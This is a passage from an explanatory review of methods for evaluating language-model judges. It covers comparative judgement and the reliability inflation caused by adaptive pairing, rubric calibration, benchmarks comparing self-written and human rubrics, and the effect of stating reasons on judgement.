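If the scores have a variance of 1 and the error variance is 0.4, reliability is 0.6. If the pairing method artificially stretches the scores to a variance of 4 while the estimated error stays the same, reliability rises to 0.9, even though the judgements are no better.

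In 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can cause this kind of inflation. As an extreme example, suppose all the essays are equally good and judges choose at random. After the first round, the software pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers. The two groups meet only in the first round, when the winners won every comparison. A Bradley–Terry model would place the groups infinitely far apart, and later rounds could not correct the mistake. Real software mixes the groups more, so the distortion is smaller.

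The criticism changed practice. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), a paper on scoring such comparisons, reports that the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive. No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The paper also points out that abandoning adaptive pairing means getting less information from each judgement. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* also attributes the problem to the adaptive part of the algorithm, not to comparison itself.

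Researchers can also measure reliability by dividing the judges into two groups, building a separate scale from each group's choices, and correlating the two scales. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies) describes this split-halves method and scale separation as the two widely used measures. Split halves are more convincing if each group also has its own pairings, since a shared adaptive schedule could introduce the same chance errors into both scales.

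Bramley's objection is relevant to schemes that choose opponents adaptively to save model calls, such as the one inspired by Swiss tournaments. In these schemes, the spread of the scores isn't good evidence that the scores are reliable. The objection doesn't apply to *JudgmentBench*, because its lawyers compared all three pairs and the researchers checked the results against a separate order.

### Using comparison for the order and a rubric for the scale

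The two methods can also work together. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use comparison to order items and a rubric to put the results for different queries on a common scale. They rank documents by relevance to a search query, not chatbot responses by quality.

The language model first scores documents in groups of ten, giving each a score from −5 to 5. The method keeps only the differences between scores in the same group, treats them as pairwise preferences, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. This gives each document a score θ, which is meaningful only within its own query. The model then answers five yes-or-no questions about every document, ranging from whether its topic is related to the query to whether it covers the topic in depth.

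The last step uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students through shared questions. Here the documents take the place of students and the five criteria are the questions. The probability that a document meets criterion c is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(τθ + α − β)))

where β is the criterion's difficulty and γ is how sharply it separates documents. The method estimates τ and α separately for each query. They stretch and shift the query's scores until they fit the answers to the five questions.

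For example, the criterion "directly answers the question" has an estimated difficulty of 0.71 and a γ of 1.16. Suppose the best documents for two queries both have θ = 1 and τ = 1, but α is 0 for the first query and −2 for the second. Their chances of meeting the criterion are then 58% and 12%. Only the calibrated scores show that the second query has no good document, because the comparison scores are the same for both.

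Because τ is always positive, calibration never changes the order of the documents within a query. The rubric therefore can't correct a mistaken comparison. If the tester calculated Kendall's tau separately for each query, it would be the same before and after calibration.

Calibration helps when comparing queries. Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade documents without seeing the model's scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 before calibration to 0.795 after it. Within queries, the comparison stage alone agreed with assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 87.4% of the pairs to which they had given different grades in 2019, and on 82.8% in 2020.

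Schmidt and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the rubric. It distinguished about as many pairs of search systems as the full method, but it left documents tied within queries. When three other language models chose between the two versions' top-ten lists, they picked the full method's list in 80.6–98.8% of queries, excluding ties. This suggests that comparison adds useful detail to the order, but these models may share the first model's biases.

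The questions for the human graders were designed to resemble the rubric, which probably improved the agreement. Both the questions and the rubric measure perceived relevance, not whether a document is correct. Cohere funded the work and sells two of the 14 search systems in the test. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a shared rubric could calibrate comparisons of chatbot responses in the same way, but they haven't tested this.

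## What does having to write the rubric add to the difficulty of ranking?

Language models make far more mistakes when they judge by criteria they wrote themselves than when people supply the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had seven models choose between two responses. On average, the models picked the response that people preferred 56% of the time with their own rubrics and 83% of the time with human-written ones. Without any rubric they got 50%, the same as guessing, so writing their own rubrics helped, but much less than receiving human-written ones.

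### Choosing, weighting and applying criteria

To score by rubric, an evaluator has to choose the criteria, decide how much each one counts, and check correctly whether each response meets them. When experts supply a weighted rubric, as in *JudgmentBench*, the evaluator only has to check the responses against it.

Suppose experts give a response 3 points for being correct, 2 for stating what is uncertain and 1 for being concise, but an evaluator that has to write its own rubric leaves out uncertainty.

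| Response | Correct | States uncertainty | Concise | Experts' total | Total without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | no | 5 | 3 |
| Q | yes | no | yes | 4 | 4 |
| R | no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| S | no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |

The shorter rubric reverses P and Q and ties R with S. Four pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau-b is 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55, even though the evaluator made every check correctly.

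The final order alone can't show which ability failed, because quite different mistakes can lead to the same tau-b. If an evaluator has the experts' rubric but overlooks P's statement of uncertainty, its totals are 3, 4, 3 and 1, and tau-b is again 0.55. It is also 0.55 if the evaluator keeps all three criteria but adds 2 points for headings, which only Q and S have (totals of 5, 6, 3 and 3). Swapping the weights for uncertainty and concision reverses only P and Q, which gives a tau of 0.67.

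A tester can separate errors in choosing criteria from errors in checking responses against them by having the same evaluator judge the same responses without a rubric, with its own rubric and with the experts' rubric. The evaluator does the checking in both rubric conditions, so the difference between their results mostly reflects the choice and weighting of criteria, though the experts' criteria may also be easier to check because of how they are worded. Errors that remain with the experts' rubric come from the checking or from the reference ordering.

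### The same models with three kinds of guidance

*RubricBench* contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria.

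| Evaluator | Human rubric | Own rubric | Gap between human and own | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 27.3 | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 27.1 | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 28.3 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 24.9 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 28.3 | 51.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 22.1 | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 40.2% |

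Zhang and colleagues report that models are 27 points more accurate with a human rubric than with their own, though the average gap over the seven models is 26.4. (For GPT-OSS-120B, the paper prints a gap of 27.3, but the two accuracies differ by 28.3.) Replacing a model's own rubric with the human one removed between half and two-thirds of its errors. On tau's scale, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored −0.22 without a rubric, 0.16 with its own and 0.70 with the human one.

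All the models except DeepSeek-v3.2 gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from writing a rubric. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance. Without a rubric, the models answered with no explicit reasoning, so part of the gain may come from reasoning before answering rather than from the criteria.

The gap is probably larger here than on ordinary responses. The researchers kept pairs that tend to mislead evaluators, such as those where the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. They also kept pairs on which models' reasoning contained two or more errors. This selection explains how two of the models could do much worse than chance.

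The human rubrics have no weights, so in both conditions the model itself decided how to combine the criteria. The 27-point difference therefore mainly reflects the choice of criteria, and *RubricBench* does not show how much worse the result would be if models also had to reproduce experts' weights.

### Which criteria the models miss

Zhang and colleagues also compared the text of human rubrics with that of rubrics a model wrote under five prompting methods. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria that people wrote, recovered the largest share of the human criteria, 53.8%. OpenRubric produced an average of 15.4 criteria per instruction and recovered 47.5% of the human criteria, but 72.6% of the criteria it produced matched nothing in the human rubric.

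The paper calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations. That seems too harsh, because the annotators listed only essential conditions and even a sensible extra criterion would count as a hallucination. But extra criteria can still change the order of the responses, as the points for headings did.

One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. Under the human rubric, a good response points out that the rate is missing and asks for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so the model ranked a response that assumed 3% above one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted code to convert every possible SQL query into a MongoDB query. The human rubric rewarded saying that this isn't realistic, but the model's rubric required full coverage and added a software library the user had never mentioned.

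The failures were worst on safety. Gemini-3-Flash got 25.3% of the safety pairs right with its own rubrics and 91.3% with the human ones, which stated when a response should refuse. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and having the models revise their rubrics made no clear difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with eight. The models probably overlook the same criteria each time, since more samples should eventually supply any left out at random. Each new sample probably also adds more irrelevant criteria.

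### Combining the criteria

With human rubrics, the models still disagreed with the human preference on 15% to 27% of pairs. Some of those preferences are surely debatable, but Zhang and colleagues also found plain mistakes. In one case, the rubric required complete code. The evaluator noted that one response didn't provide it, but chose that response for its better explanation. In another, the evaluator decided that both responses had failed an essential requirement, and chose between them by counting how many criteria each had met.

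Fixed weights would stop an evaluator from improvising, but experts don't necessarily add up points. Suppose an expert judges each response by its lower score, and three responses score 5 and 5, 9 and 4, and 4 and 9 for accuracy and clarity. The expert puts the 5-and-5 response first. No weights can produce that ranking, because the other two average 6.5 on each criterion, so at least one of them always gets a higher total.

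Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study this problem in general, assuming only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall judgement. They prove that for some preferences of this kind, a model that adds up separate contributions from each criterion can rank items about as badly as guessing. This is a worst case, but in a study they cite on which patients should get a kidney first, 10 of the 20 participants did use thresholds or other non-linear rules.

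Code can express such rules. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models turn criteria into Python programs that score responses without an evaluator. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can reward responses that suggest alternatives and penalise those that recommend amoxicillin without a warning.

| Accuracy on preferred responses | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
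|---|---|---|---|
| Human criteria, applied by Qwen3-30B | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best of nine programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The middle row overstates how well the programs do, because it reports the best of nine, chosen after they were scored. The worst scored 40% on HealthBench. The last row doesn't show that rubrics do more harm than good, because GPT-5.5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-30B, and the human criteria were general qualities such as cogency, with one list for a whole benchmark. It would be fairer to compare against GPT-5.5 applying the human criteria, but the main results of Dhole and colleagues don't include that.

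### Rubrics that have to order eight responses

*RubricBench* tests only pairs. *GenRubric*, from August 2026, comes closer to testing full rankings, because it compares how a generated rubric and an expert-written one order the same eight responses. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, did all the scoring. Both kinds of rubric include weights, so the test covers weighting as well as the choice of criteria.

Agreement was low throughout. The best general model, GPT-5.2, had a tau-b of only 0.352. The largest model that Chen and colleagues trained for the task, with 14 billion parameters, reached 0.370, up from 0.133 before training.

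Most of that improvement came from imitating about 207,000 example rubrics, which raised tau-b to 0.308. The rest came from reinforcement learning without human labels. The model writes eight rubrics for a question, a second model writes one response to fit each rubric, and every rubric then scores every response. A rubric gets a high reward if its response also scores well under the others. A narrow rubric tends to get a low reward, because its response leaves out things the other rubrics include. For the 8-billion-parameter version, this reward alone raised tau-b from 0.254 to 0.353, and adding smaller rewards for telling responses apart and avoiding repetition raised it to 0.364.

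The scores can't reveal an omission that all eight rubrics share, such as leaving out uncertainty. The results on *RubricBench* suggest that shared omissions are common, so it is somewhat surprising that the training worked as well as it did.

*GenRubric* also uses as its reference the order that Qwen3.5-27B produces from an expert's rubric, rather than the expert's own ordering. Since the same model makes both orders being compared, its checking errors may recur in both and raise the agreement. Experts' rubrics also do not fully capture their preferences. In *EuroExec*, the tau between an expert's direct ranking and the same expert's rubric scores was 0.77. *Rubricon* (2026) shares *GenRubric*'s design and limitation, reporting rank correlations between generated and expert rubrics on four benchmarks.

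### Learning criteria from preferences

An evaluator can also infer criteria from examples of what people prefer. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Auto-Rubric. A language model receives two responses, with the preferred one marked, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice. It then applies the criteria to the pair and revises them if they favour the wrong response. As criteria accumulate, the method keeps a small set that differ as much as possible in meaning.

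After 70 pairs, the method had about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings. Using them, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. A reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.20%. But Qwen3-8B already scored about 74.4% without a rubric, so the 70 pairs added only about 6.5 points to what it had learned elsewhere.

These results are consistent with *RubricBench* because Auto-Rubric learns from pairs labelled with the winner, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric under their conditions, Gemini-3-Flash scored 56.8%, hardly more than the 56.4% with no rubric.

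A criterion can also reproduce a preference without being the reason for it. If people prefer response A to response B in the tenant's case, "gives practical steps" and "is longer" would both pass Auto-Rubric's check. Only pairs in which the longer response loses can rule out length. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has the same problem because it too derives criteria by contrasting a chosen response with a rejected one and keeps those consistent with the choice.

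### Can stating reasons make judgement worse?

Having to give reasons sometimes makes people's judgements agree less with those of experts. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th. Some students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Everyone then rated the jams. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their studies and 0.11 for those who gave reasons for their tastes.

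The difference of 0.44 is unlikely to be due to chance. Random orders of five items have correlations with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the students' correlations varied that much and the groups were about equal in size, the difference would be roughly three standard errors. But everyone tasted the same five jams, so the result might not hold for other jams.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose between university courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who rated every attribute of every course both agreed less with expert opinion than a control group did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. The second effect resembles the result in *JudgmentBench*, where lawyers' rubric scores barely separated the documents.

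There are several reasons not to apply this directly to language models. Students have few words for how jam tastes, and Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) expect giving reasons to change people's attitudes mainly when they know little about the subject. Most of the students also had to remember all five jams while they wrote. According to the MIT Press Reader, a footnote in the original study reports that five participants who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed better with the experts. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but a language model has all the responses in its context and wouldn't need to remember them.

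The follow-up evidence is thin. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* describes a study in which people who deliberated over a choice of poster were less happy with it a few weeks later, which is not the same as disagreeing with experts. A teaching guide by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel gives correlations near 0.6 and below 0.2 for the jam test, but these look like the original results, rounded. Neither source provides an independent repeat of the jam test, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

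Most of the evidence from language models, however, suggests that writing criteria helps. All seven models in *RubricBench* did at least slightly better with their own rubrics than with none. There were exceptions on particular kinds of task. On science and maths, DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 47.2% when it wrote criteria with CheckEval, although it hardly changed with OpenRubric (55.6%). Reasoning before answering can also make an evaluator's pairwise choices less transitive. So stating criteria can harm a model's judgement, but this seems to depend on the task and on how the model writes the criteria.

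### Whether the stated rubric is the one the evaluator used

In the jam study, the students' reasons closely matched the ratings they gave afterwards, so the reasons seem to have described their judgement fairly well, but by then that judgement had moved away from the experts'. The students may also have made their ratings fit the reasons they had just written, because they wanted to appear consistent.

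Evaluators don't always follow their own criteria, though. Kitch and Shah used reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, to learn how reviewers typically turn their scores for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall rating. They then looked for reviews whose rating didn't fit the reviewer's own scores. In a simplified model, nearly 16% of paper decisions would change if every reviewer combined the scores in the typical way. A mismatch means that the criterion scores don't fully explain the rating, but it isn't always an error, because the reviewer may have had good reasons that the three criteria don't cover.

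A tester can check an evaluator in a similar way by having it rank the responses directly, scoring them with the rubric it wrote, and computing tau between the two orders. If the evaluator ranks four responses Q, P, R, S but its rubric gives P, Q, R, S, tau is 0.67. Tau was 0.77 for experts in *EuroExec*, so the tester should not expect a perfect match.

Even a tau of 1 wouldn't prove that the evaluator used its rubric. An evaluator that prefers long responses could write criteria such as "gives background" and "includes examples", and the two orders would agree. A more informative test is to change one response so that it fails a single criterion but otherwise stays as similar as possible. If many such edits never change a response's rank, even among close competitors, the evaluator probably wasn't using that criterion.

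### Scoring the ranking and the rubric together

A test can require an evaluator to rank the responses and write the rubric, and count a prompt as passed only if both are good enough. *RankJudge*, which uses planted flaws, already works somewhat like this. Such joint scores are easy to misread.

Suppose an evaluator's rankings pass on 60% of prompts and its rubrics on 50%. The two rates don't determine how often both pass on the same prompt.

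| How the passes overlap | Both pass | Rankings that pass where the rubric passes |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 10% | 20% |
| Independently | 30% | 60% |
| As much as possible | 50% | 100% |

The joint score is below 60% in every row, although the evaluator ranks equally well in all of them. A drop from 60% to 30% therefore doesn't show that writing the rubric made ranking harder. To find out, the tester has to compare the ranking score alone, with and without the instruction to write a rubric.

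A high overlap doesn't show that good rubrics cause good rankings either. If both pass on 45% of prompts, rankings pass on 90% of the prompts with a good rubric and 30% of the others. That could happen because the rubric guides the ranking, or because some prompts are easier.

The joint score also depends on what counts as a good rubric. Matching its text against an expert's, as Zhang and colleagues did, penalises every missing criterion, even one that doesn't affect the order. If P, Q, R and S were all concise, leaving out concision would lower each total by 1 point and leave the order unchanged. Comparing the orders that two rubrics produce, as in *GenRubric*, does not count such omissions, but the same rubric could then pass with one set of responses and fail with another. The two measures can differ a lot in practice. In *RubricBench*, OpenRubric recovered 47.5% of the human criteria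 and another method, RocketEval, recovered 35.4%, but with Gemini-3-Flash their accuracies were similar, at 58.1% and 56.6%.

The evidence on combining ranking with rubric writing is still indirect. *RubricBench* measures choices between two responses, and *GenRubric* measures full orderings but has no condition in which the evaluator ranks without a rubric. Neither tests evaluators on ranking several responses and writing a rubric in the same task, with experts' orderings and rubrics as the references.
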